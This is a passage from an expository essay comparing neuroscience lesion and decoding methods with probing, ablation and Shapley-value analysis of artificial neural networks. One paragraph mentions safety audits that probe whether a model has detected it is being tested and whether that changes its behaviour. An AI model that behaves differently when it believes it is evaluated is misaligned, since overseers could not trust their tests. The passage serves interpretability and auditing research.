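Decoding can even point to the wrong brain region. Most cells in visual area MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1, yet decoders read direction from fMRI more reliably in V1. This seems to come from a bias, absent in MT, in how strongly V1 responds to different directions. A researcher who relied on decoding accuracy alone would wrongly conclude that V1 is more specialised for motion than MT.

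Part of this argument depends on the limits of brain scanners, which don't affect a probe in an artificial network. But a probe will still use any difference in the activations that improves its predictions, including differences that later layers don't use.

### Comparing decoders with behaviour

Information about objects is widespread in the visual system. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which James Haxby's group could still tell when people were looking at faces after excluding the brain's best-known face area from the analysis. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tried to identify which of this information the brain might use to categorise objects.

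A linear decoder draws a boundary between patterns of activity, for example between those evoked by animate objects and those evoked by inanimate ones. The farther a pattern lies from the boundary, the more clearly it belongs to one category. If the brain uses the same information to categorise objects, people should be faster to categorise those whose patterns lie far from the boundary.

The researchers used fMRI scans from two experiments, each with 15 people, who viewed pictures of 92 objects in one and 118 in the other. They trained a decoder on each small cluster of neighbouring voxels. They recruited other people online, 50 for each distinction, to categorise the same pictures as quickly as they could. The table gives the number of voxels where the decoder worked, and how many of those had distances from the decoder's boundary that also predicted reaction times for the first category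 named.

| Distinction | Decodable | Also predicts reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, experiment 1 | 11,745 | 6,410 |
| Animate or inanimate, experiment 2 | 8,824 | 2,015 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

Researchers could decode whether an object was animate from any stage of the ventral visual stream, the pathway that supports object recognition. The share of voxels that also predicted reaction times rose from the early visual areas to the later ones.

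Grootswagers and colleagues point out that a correlation with reaction time doesn't establish a causal link. The lack of a correlation is also weak evidence that the brain doesn't use the information. They found no voxels that predicted reaction times for inanimate objects, although people can categorise those too. The scans and reaction times also came from different people, which would make a real relationship harder to detect.

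### Removing information from a language model

AI researchers can test more directly whether a model uses information, by changing that information inside the model and checking whether its output changes. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that showed why this is necessary. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task they were trained on. Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and measured the effect on its behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on it.

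In such a test on the plus-sign network, we remove orientation by subtracting the part of each activation pattern that lies along the direction (1, −1). The activations for the vertical and horizontal bars, (5, 0) and (0, 5), both become (2.5, 2.5), so the probe can no longer distinguish them. The second-layer unit still has an activation of 0 for both bars and 1 for the plus sign, which confirms that it wasn't using orientation.

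In a large model, the result of removing a property can be harder to interpret. If two properties share a direction, removing one also damages the other, and the researcher may attribute the effect to the wrong one. If the model also encodes the property along a direction that the probe missed, its behaviour may not change even though it uses the property.

The distinction between containing information and using it matters for safety audits that look for signs that a model has detected it is being tested. A probe can find this information without showing whether it makes the model behave better. To find out, researchers would have to suppress or change the information and see whether the behaviour changes, which is the kind of test Hu and colleagues recommend.

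### Does selectivity predict importance?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend more on selective units than on others. They studied three image classifiers: a network with two hidden layers that recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet).

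They ablated one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero, then measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In the two larger networks, which were convolutional, each unit was a feature map, the set of activations produced by applying the same weights at every position in the image. They measured selectivity with CCMAS, which compares a unit's mean activation for images in a class with its mean activation for images outside that class.

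Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. The negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units also did no more damage than ablating others.

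Morcos and colleagues had other reasons to doubt that selective units are valuable. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying networks by finding the inputs that most activate single units "may be misleading".

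They also noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features that several classes share, such as wheels or fur. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles. A unit that responded equally to every animal and never to a vehicle would score only 0.29 on their scale from 0 to 1, although it separates the two groups perfectly. This can't fully explain their result, because they found much the same when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, a measure that includes information about several classes.

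### Losses hidden in the average

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but measured accuracy for each class separately. In a version of AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, they ablated a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

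The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Ablating a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Ablating more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class but less damage overall, so Zhou and colleagues both reproduced and qualified the earlier finding.

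Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class is likely to do badly by chance. To check for this, the researchers also ablated random directions, and this did less damage to the worst-hit class than ablating units did. They then used units' selectivity to predict which class ablating each unit would harm most. Trained on three networks, the predictor was right for 38% of the units in two others, far better than chance.

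In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ablated several units together in another place classifier, VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much each mattered for recognising a given class. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses.

The table shows how ablating different sets of units affects accuracy. The ski resort figures measure how well the network tells ski resorts from all other places, weighting both groups equally, so guessing would score 50%. For the all-classes figures, the network has to choose among 365 classes of place, so guessing would score 0.27%.

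| Units ablated | Ski resorts | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The fall from 81.4% to 53.5% is larger than it may look. If the network almost never mistakes other places for ski resorts, it recognised about 63% of the ski resorts before the ablation and 7% after it. Across the 365 classes, ablating the 20 most important units for a class lowered the network's accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while ablating the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on different ones, so chance in the ranking can't explain the result.

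They chose these units for their importance, so the ski-resort result alone doesn't show that selective units matter more than others. But they also found that the units that best matched a recognisable concept tended to be important for many classes. A snow unit, for example, could help identify several kinds of place without being very selective for any one of them.

Bau and colleagues also changed units in a network that generates images. Ablating 20 units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree pixels from pictures of churches and left other objects intact. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings, but only where a door made sense, such as in place of a window but not in the sky. Whether the network draws a door therefore depends on both the door units and the rest of the picture.

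### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that has already learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation therefore can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. It can also miss the importance of a property that several units share, because the other units remain when one is removed.

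They therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Setting α to −1 in an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. In a CIFAR-10 network, a negative α could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by around 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy was about 25%.

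A network might avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to directions across several units. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that this wasn't the main explanation, because the most selective directions they could find also became less selective as the penalty increased. In the last two convolutional layers, however, these directions stayed about as selective as before, perhaps because those layers are so close to the output, which has to separate the classes.

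*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a follow-up in which reducing class selectivity also made networks more robust to corrupted images, and suggests that selectivity in single units may be a "red herring". The experiments show that image classifiers can work well with much less selectivity, but not that a network which has already learned selective units can do without them.

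### How the choice of outcome changes the answer

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured after ablation. Suppose a network recognises 100 classes. Ablating a highly selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 30 percentage points and doesn't affect the others. Ablating an unselective unit lowers accuracy on every class by one point.

| Unit ablated | Loss on worst-hit class | Average loss |
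|---|---|---|
| Selective | 30 points | 0.3 points |
| Unselective | 1 point | 1 point |

The unselective unit is over three times as important as the selective one when measured by average damage, but the selective unit is 30 times as important when measured by damage to the worst-hit class. In a network with many units of both kinds, selectivity would correlate negatively with overall damage, as in the CIFAR-10 network, and positively with damage to particular classes, as Zhou and colleagues found.

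Gale and colleagues found conflicts between selectivity measures. Those conflicts don't explain this difference, because Zhou and colleagues used the same formula as Morcos and colleagues and got both results from the same ablations.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) points out that even if selectivity doesn't predict a unit's overall importance, another property might. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's weights was related to both the overall loss and the loss on the worst-hit class. Size is a less reliable guide to the importance of individual weights. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the largest 10% of weights with the weights whose removal affected accuracy most, and found that the two groups overlapped by about 25% at most. They also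 measured importance by disturbing weights and by removing them and retraining the network. They reported the three results separately because a weight that is important by one measure may not be by another.

### Driving and suppressing face cells

A natural test for face-selective neurons is whether stimulating them changes the perception of faces. In 2006, Afraz and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex with weak electric currents, and the monkeys became more likely to classify noisy pictures as faces. In 2017, Moeller and colleagues stimulated face patches, which are clusters of face-selective cells, and changed how monkeys judged faces and some other objects. Hu and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that these cells are causally involved in seeing faces. The effect on other objects suggests that "face cell" is an incomplete description of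 what the cells do.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found something similar in an artificial network. They trained AlexNet to tell images apart without category labels, then used standard images for finding category-selective regions in people to identify units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. To test recognition, they trained a simple classifier to predict the 1,000 ImageNet categories from the network's final features.

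They then set all the face-selective units to zero. Accuracy on the ten categories most affected fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Ablating the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on those categories by 2.4 points. They chose the ten categories using one set of images and measured the losses on another.

ImageNet has no "face" category, so the losses also show what else the face units contribute to. Several of the worst-hit categories were dog breeds, and others were objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Ablating the word-selective units harmed recognition of insects and padlocks, which a researcher who knew only the units' labels would not have expected.

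How strongly each category normally activated the units was a better guide to how much accuracy it would lose. Categories that activated a group of units more tended to lose more accuracy when the group was ablated. Across the 1,000 categories, the correlation between activation and the change in accuracy averaged −0.57. It was close to zero when Prince and colleagues ablated random groups of the same size. Activation is therefore useful evidence about a unit's role, although a correlation of −0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in accuracy changes between categories.

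In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that processes images, sound and text. They assigned its units positions on a flat sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond alike. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed clusters of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and objects. The researchers both suppressed and stimulated the face units.

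Suppressing the 10% of units in the model's vision component that were most selective for faces reduced its accuracy at identifying faces to nearly zero. It could still recognise bodies, scenes and objects about as well as before. Suppressing the units for the other categories left face identification almost intact. When the researchers instead stimulated 15% of the face-selective units, the model reported a face for nearly every image. Stimulating the body, scene or object units had similar but much weaker effects.

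AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the face units are necessary and sufficient for the model to perceive faces. The suppression result supports the claim that they are necessary in this model, but not in every model. The driving result shows that activity in these units makes later parts of the model respond as if a face were present. It doesn't show that the units work alone under normal conditions, because the rest of the model was still running when the researchers drove them.

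The clusters also make the experiments more like those in animals. An electric current affects many neurons near the electrode's tip, so stimulating face cells in a monkey is practical only because they sit close together. Software can change any set of units, wherever they are, as Prince and colleagues did in a network without such clusters.

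## What does brain damage show about what the damaged part does?

Suppressing the face units in an artificial network can leave it unable to identify faces, and the obvious conclusion is that those units identify faces. Neurologists have reasoned the same way since the nineteenth century. If damage to part P of the brain leaves a patient unable to do task T, they infer that P does T.

The most famous early case is Louis Victor Leborgne, who could say little except the syllable "tan", although he seemed to understand what people said to him. When he died in 1861, the surgeon Paul Broca examined his brain and found damage to the left frontal lobe. After seeing more patients like him, Broca concluded that speech depends on this area, now called Broca's area. His work became the standard example of localisation, the idea that particular mental abilities depend on particular brain regions.

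*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) says the main strength of evidence from brain damage is that it is causal. But researchers can't rule out that earlier small strokes or a pre-existing impairment contributed to a patient's deficit.

A symptom also doesn't show by itself which area is damaged. Damage to Broca's area can cause trouble speaking, but so can damage elsewhere. According to *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (2023), some researchers wrongly inferred damage to Broca's area from Broca's aphasia, a speech disorder. If an ability depends on several areas, its loss shows only that at least one of them has failed. Surgeons face a related problem when they stimulate a site before an operation to see whether disrupting it causes a symptom. Sparing that site doesn't guarantee that the patient will avoid the symptom,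 because removing tissue elsewhere could also cause it.

Lesions can also cut the fibres that connect regions. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2015) re-examined Leborgne and two other famous patients as cases of disconnection. A patient could in principle lose an ability this way even if every region that carries it out survived.

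### Lashley's rats

In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats, removed parts of their cortex and tested what they remembered. Davies quotes his summary of the results in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Rats that had learned to tell bright from dark lost this habit only if Lashley damaged the striate area, which receives visual input. Rats that had learned to run a maze lost that habit if he destroyed the striate area or any other area of the same size. Lesions of more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed performance in a complex maze, but the habit of running a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50%.

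Lashley called this mass action, meaning that the amount of cortex lost mattered more than its location. His brightness experiment is good evidence for localisation, so his results don't refute it in general. But they show that a single lesion can mislead. If he had damaged only the striate area and tested only the maze, he might have concluded that rats store their memory of mazes there.

The maze results could also occur if each ability the rat uses is localised. A rat may find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, which depend on different areas. Any large lesion would then remove something the rat relied on.

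### The howling radio

Around 1960 the British psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a resistor can make a radio howl, but that the resistor's function isn't to suppress howls. It might, for example, limit the current in an amplifier that might become unstable without it. The howl comes from the rest of the circuit working without the resistor.

A lesion shows how the rest of the brain works without the damaged part, which may be very different from what the part did. Researchers who disabled transistors in a simulated microprocessor later met the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe it as a difference between causal relevance and causal role. If a radio howls when a resistor is removed, the resistor matters to the sound, but an engineer would need to know the circuit to say what the resistor does.

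### Double dissociation

Suppose damage to the temporal lobes impairs an animal's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This is a single dissociation. It could mean that the temporal lobes are specialised for vision, or only that the visual task is easier to disrupt. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares the second possibility to a knee injury that stops someone running but not walking, because walking also uses the knee but puts less strain on it.

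In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second lesion, in a different place, with the opposite effect. If the first lesion impairs a visual task but spares a touch task, and the second does the reverse, the visual task can't just be more easily disrupted by brain damage. Teuber called this pair of results a double dissociation.

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a well-known example from reading disorders. One patient, K.T., could read every regular word and every invented word in a test, but only 47% of irregular words (such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint"). Another patient, W.B., could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have two routes for reading aloud, one that retrieves the pronunciation of whole words and one that converts letters into sounds by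 rule. On this view, K.T. had lost much of the whole-word route, and W.B. had lost the rules.

Davies lists three assumptions behind this kind of reasoning:

- **Modularity:** the mind consists of partly independent components.
- **Subtractivity:** damage can remove or impair components but can't create new ones, and the intact components keep working as before.
- **Universality:** everyone has the same components before the damage.

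If subtractivity is false, K.T.'s remaining abilities might come from a reorganised system that no healthy person has. If universality is false, K.T. and W.B. might have read in different ways even before their brain damage, and their combined results would not describe anyone's mind.

A single system can also produce a double dissociation if two tasks depend on it in different ways. For example, one patient might have lost a little of a shared resource and the other most of it.

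| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 90% | 70% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 20% | 40% |

Patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does the reverse, but both tasks depend on a single shared resource rather than separate modules. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. They can check for it by comparing the patients with each other on each task. If losing more of the resource never improves performance, the patient with more of it left must do at least as well as the other on both tasks, as patient A does here. A single shared resource therefore can't explain a case where each patient outperforms the other on one task.

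### A double dissociation without separate modules

Even results that pass this check don't prove that each task has its own module. Bullinaria describes two patients with deep dyslexia, which causes errors of meaning such as reading "forest" as "tree". C.A.V. correctly read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Each did better than the other on one kind of word, so the obvious explanation is that the brain handles abstract and concrete words separately.

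In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced the same pattern in an artificial network with no separate components for the two kinds of word. He and Tim Shallice had trained it to read 40 words by converting their letters into meanings and the meanings into sounds. The network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten units in between. One of these, the "clean-up" layer, exchanged signals with the meaning units to correct a rough or incomplete meaning until it matched a known word.

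Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, which gave the clean-up layer more information for correcting errors. When damage to the connections from the letters made the initial meaning less accurate, the network could often repair it for concrete words but was less able to do so for abstract ones. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but concrete words relied more on the clean-up connections, so damage there impaired them more than abstract words.

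The double dissociation correctly showed that the two sites contributed differently to reading. But calling them "the abstract-word module" and "the concrete-word module" would have misdescribed what they did, a mistake like the one Gregory warned about with the resistor.

Plaut also cautioned against drawing conclusions from single patients, because lesions of the same size could have different effects. Malharin and colleagues tested this in a simpler network with only letter units, meaning units and two sets of connections. They trained ten versions of the network, made ten copies of each to simulate 100 patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. A researcher who compared one patient of each kind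 would have found a double dissociation, even though both had damage to the same set of connections. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more.

This is a weaker challenge than Plaut's, because Malharin and colleagues counted any patient who did worse on one kind of word, even if the difference was modest. But it supports the warning in Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) that apparent double dissociations may be the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose equally damaged patients score the same on two tasks on average, and the difference between each patient's two scores has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 200 patients, four or five would do at least 20 points better on the first task, and as many would do that much better on the second. If researchers published only these cases, they would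 appear to have found two distinct disorders.

Davies replies that neuropsychologists infer modules because they are the best explanation available, just as psychologists draw conclusions from reaction times. They never needed double dissociations to be proof, since no scientific theory follows logically from the evidence for it. Teuber did write that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", but by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty. Networks like Plaut's supply rival explanations, which researchers have to compare with the modular one using all the evidence about a particular disorder. Davies adds that the locations of the lesions can help them choose.

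Bullinaria argues that the dispute over Plaut's network is mostly about whether to call its two damaged sites "modules". He is more sceptical of some other simulations, because a single unit in a small network can have so much influence that removing it causes unpredictable errors, which can look like double dissociations. When he and Nick Chater used larger networks, this effect disappeared, and damage consistently affected regular items less than irregular ones. He estimates that avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. But he also obtained a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones in a network without modules.

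Davies convincingly defends double dissociation as evidence. The reply also means that the strength of that evidence depends on which other explanations researchers have thought of and ruled out.

### Damage that spreads

A lesion can impair a task by disrupting a healthy region elsewhere, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. This can produce a perfect double dissociation between two regions that do neither task. Suppose region Q does task 1 but needs a steady background signal from region P, and region S does task 2 but needs a similar signal from region R. Damage to P stops task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to R does the reverse. By Teuber's reasoning, we would conclude that P does task 1 and R does task 2, although P only keeps Q active and R only keeps S active.

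Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage in a model of the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. They damaged one part at a time and calculated how much activity in the other parts fell. When they applied the usual rules for inferring function from damage, every rule, including double dissociation, "readily misattributed function to structure". They could recover reliable information from lesions in a much simpler network, but only with a method that also used the network's pattern of connections. They considered knowledge of the connections necessary but not sufficient for such inferences.

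A second lesion can even undo the effects of the first. In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats ignored objects on one side after he removed the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain. When he then damaged the superior colliculus on the intact side, the cats began to respond to those objects again. The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head. One explanation of this "Sprague effect" is that the two colliculi inhibit each other. On this account, removing the cortex weakened the colliculus on the same side, and the other colliculus suppressed it until the second lesion reduced that inhibition.

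After the first lesion, the visual cortex seemed necessary for noticing objects on the affected side. The second lesion showed that the cat could notice them without the visual cortex, as long as nothing suppressed the remaining pathway.

### Brief silencing and permanent lesions

The effects of damage also change over time. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compares permanent lesions with brief interference in rats and zebra finches, using skills that the animals couldn't practise while they recovered. It reports that brief interference severely disrupted skills that survived the permanent loss of the same area.

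Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, which the rats did with a precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this 5 to 10 days after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, the rats' timing and movements deteriorated badly, even though the drug affected a much smaller area than the lesions had. Briefly stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of the injected rats, and ten days after that it performed as well as it had before the lesion.

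The finch experiments helped explain the difference. A male zebra finch sings a learned song whose timing depends on a brain area called HVC. Another area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC. After researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were normal. When the researchers silenced Nif with the drug muscimol in five other birds, their songs broke down into something like the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. Injecting the drug above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect on the song, so the breakdown probably wasn't caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

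The researchers then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side, and got usable results from four birds. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. HVC's background activity recovered over several hours, the song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing had returned by the third. In a computer model, neurons that adjusted their own excitability to restore their usual firing rate produced a similar recovery. The model supports this explanation of the birds' recovery, but Otchy and colleagues don't rule out other mechanisms.

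They call Nif's role in singing "permissive" because HVC normally needs input from Nif to work but gets no essential information about the song from it. An "instructive" area would supply such information. Someone who had only silenced Nif would probably have concluded, wrongly, that it stored or produced part of the song.

Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that if an animal recovers, either the damaged area was never directly involved or another area has taken over its function. Otchy and colleagues could largely exclude relearning, because the rats and birds recovered their own distinctive movements and songs without practice. But their results apply only to performing a learned skill. Rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task, and Nif helps young finches learn their songs by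 imitation.

The extent of the damage also affects what researchers conclude. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (2022), a review of studies of the auditory cortex, notes that silencing tissue beyond the target area can make the target seem more important than it is, while silencing only part of the target can make it seem unimportant.

### When another part can take over

Some brain areas can replace each other immediately. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes, and stimulating either triggers an eye movement. According to *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion methods, permanently removing either area in animals causes only a temporary problem with these movements, but removing both causes a lasting one.

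*Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar backup in mice. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, stayed active while a mouse waited to make a movement it had already planned. When the researchers briefly silenced this area on one side of the brain, the activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but it did not return when they silenced both sides. The intact side had therefore been restoring the plan to the silenced one. Each side could still maintain the activity by itself after the researchers cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres.

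A follow-up study, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021), measured how little this affected behaviour. Mice felt an object with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds and then licked to the left or right to report where it had been. They chose correctly in 83.9% of normal trials and in 77.3% of trials when the researchers silenced one side. A researcher who tested only one side at a time might have concluded that this part of the cortex mattered little.

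The backup also differed between mice. In some, each side kept its information about the choice while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side wiped out the information on the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. Strain, sex and age didn't explain the difference. In other mice trained with the object on the other side of the face, the right side became dominant. These results make the assumption of universality harder to defend, because the same lesion could have different effects on healthy animals that had learned the same task.

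### Sharing credit between parts

Single lesions can miss a part's contribution when another part can take its place. Suppose a system works only if part C works and at least one of parts A and B works. Removing either A or B alone has no effect because the other is still there, while removing C stops the system. If we score each part by the performance lost when we remove it alone, A and B get 0 and C gets 1, even though removing A and B together also stops the system.

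Multi-lesion analysis tests parts in combination. One version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. We start with no working parts, add them one at a time, and credit each part with the change in performance when we add it. We then average this credit over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Sᵢ and i) − v(Sᵢ)]

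Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of part i, n is the number of parts, Sᵢ is the set of parts already present when we add i, and v is the system's performance with a given set of parts. The sum covers all n! orders in which we can add the parts. In the example, performance is 1 if the system works and 0 if it doesn't, so in each order the part that makes the system start working gets all the credit.

| Order of adding parts | Part that makes the system work |
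|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. They add up to 1, the performance of the whole system, and they correctly give A and B some of the credit.

However, Shapley values don't show how the parts work together. A different system works if C works or if A and B both work. Its Shapley values are also 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, but it has no essential part.

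| Parts removed | C and at least one of A and B | C, or both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works |
| B | Works | Works |
| C | Fails | Works |
| A and B | Fails | Works |
| A and C | Fails | Fails |
| B and C | Fails | Fails |

To tell such systems apart, researchers can measure how two parts interact. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) takes the Shapley value of the two parts treated as a single unit and subtracts each part's Shapley value when the other is missing. For A and B in the first system, this gives 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, and the negative sign means that the parts duplicate each other. In the second system, it gives 1/2 − 0 − 0 = 1/2, so A and B achieve more together than separately.

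The main drawback is the number of lesions required. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations of working and missing parts, or 8 for three parts, 524,288 for 19 and about 10³⁰ for 100. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, but 1,000 orders of 19 parts still require about 19,000 tests. This is feasible in software but not in an animal, because permanent lesions can't be reversed between tests. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (2016) considers using the approach with patients, but strokes produce only some of the combinations researchers want to compare.

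### Lesions in a network that plays a video game

Fakhar and Hilgetag tested multi-lesion analysis on a 19-unit artificial neural network that played *Space Invaders*, in which the player shoots descending aliens and avoids their fire. The network took 12 numbers summarizing the screen as input and chose one of six actions. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person, so it had learned something but was not a strong player.

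They first removed every unit and every connection one at a time. Removing unit 0 had almost no effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. These results seem contradictory, since removing the unit also removes that connection.

| Removed | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| Unit 0 and all its connections | Almost none |
| Unit 0's connection to itself | Severe damage |
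| The connection from input −4 to unit 0 | Almost none |
| Both of these connections | Play is restored |

Unit 0 stands for "do nothing". Input −4 tends to activate it, and the unit's connection to itself keeps its activation low. Without that connection, unit 0 becomes too active and the player freezes. The player doesn't freeze if the input is also removed, or if the whole unit is removed. The last row is a Sprague effect in a network with fixed weights, so the effect doesn't require learning or recovery.

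The multi-lesion analysis gave unit 0 the highest Shapley value and traced its importance to its connection to itself. It also gave the connection from input −4 a negative value, because this connection often made play worse in networks with other damage. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider this ranking more accurate than the one from single lesions, which did not reveal this harm.

Calling unit 0 the most important unit is still questionable, because the network plays about as well without it. A part's Shapley value averages its contribution over networks with any number of other parts missing. Because the parts are added in random order, half of the others are missing on average when a given part joins, so its value depends heavily on networks far more damaged than the one the researcher wants to understand. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that the values don't show what a part computes. They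 found the explanation by using the values to choose which units to examine, then looking at how those units' activity changed during the game.

### What H.M.'s memory loss established

In 1953, a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. Afterward, H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events, although he could still hold a short list of numbers in mind and carry on a conversation. Unlike the finches, he never recovered before his death in 2008, and no other part of his brain took over the lost function.

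H.M.'s case is strong evidence that he needed some of the removed tissue to form new long-term memories, but not for short-term memory. It doesn't establish that the tissue stored those memories, or how it helped to form them. The operation also removed several structures, including much of the hippocampus. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues include H.M. among their cases of disconnection.

His case alone could fit a model in which information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, and the damage affected only the later stage. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then described K.F., a patient who could repeat back only one or two numbers but had normal long-term memory. If long-term memory depended on the short-term store that K.F. had lost, his long-term memory should have been impaired too.

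Lesions can rule out a model in this way without showing which remaining model is right. Chater, Bullinaria's collaborator, doubts that double dissociations can reliably reveal the mind's structure, but accepts that even a single dissociation can be a problem for a particular theory. His example is that some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

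## What does disabling part of an AI model show about that part?

AI researchers can disable any part of a network for a single input and then restore it exactly, which avoids the imprecise damage and unknown medical history that complicate brain lesion studies. But the later layers still require a value in place of the disabled part's output. The researcher has to choose that value, and the result depends on the choice.

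### Choosing a replacement value

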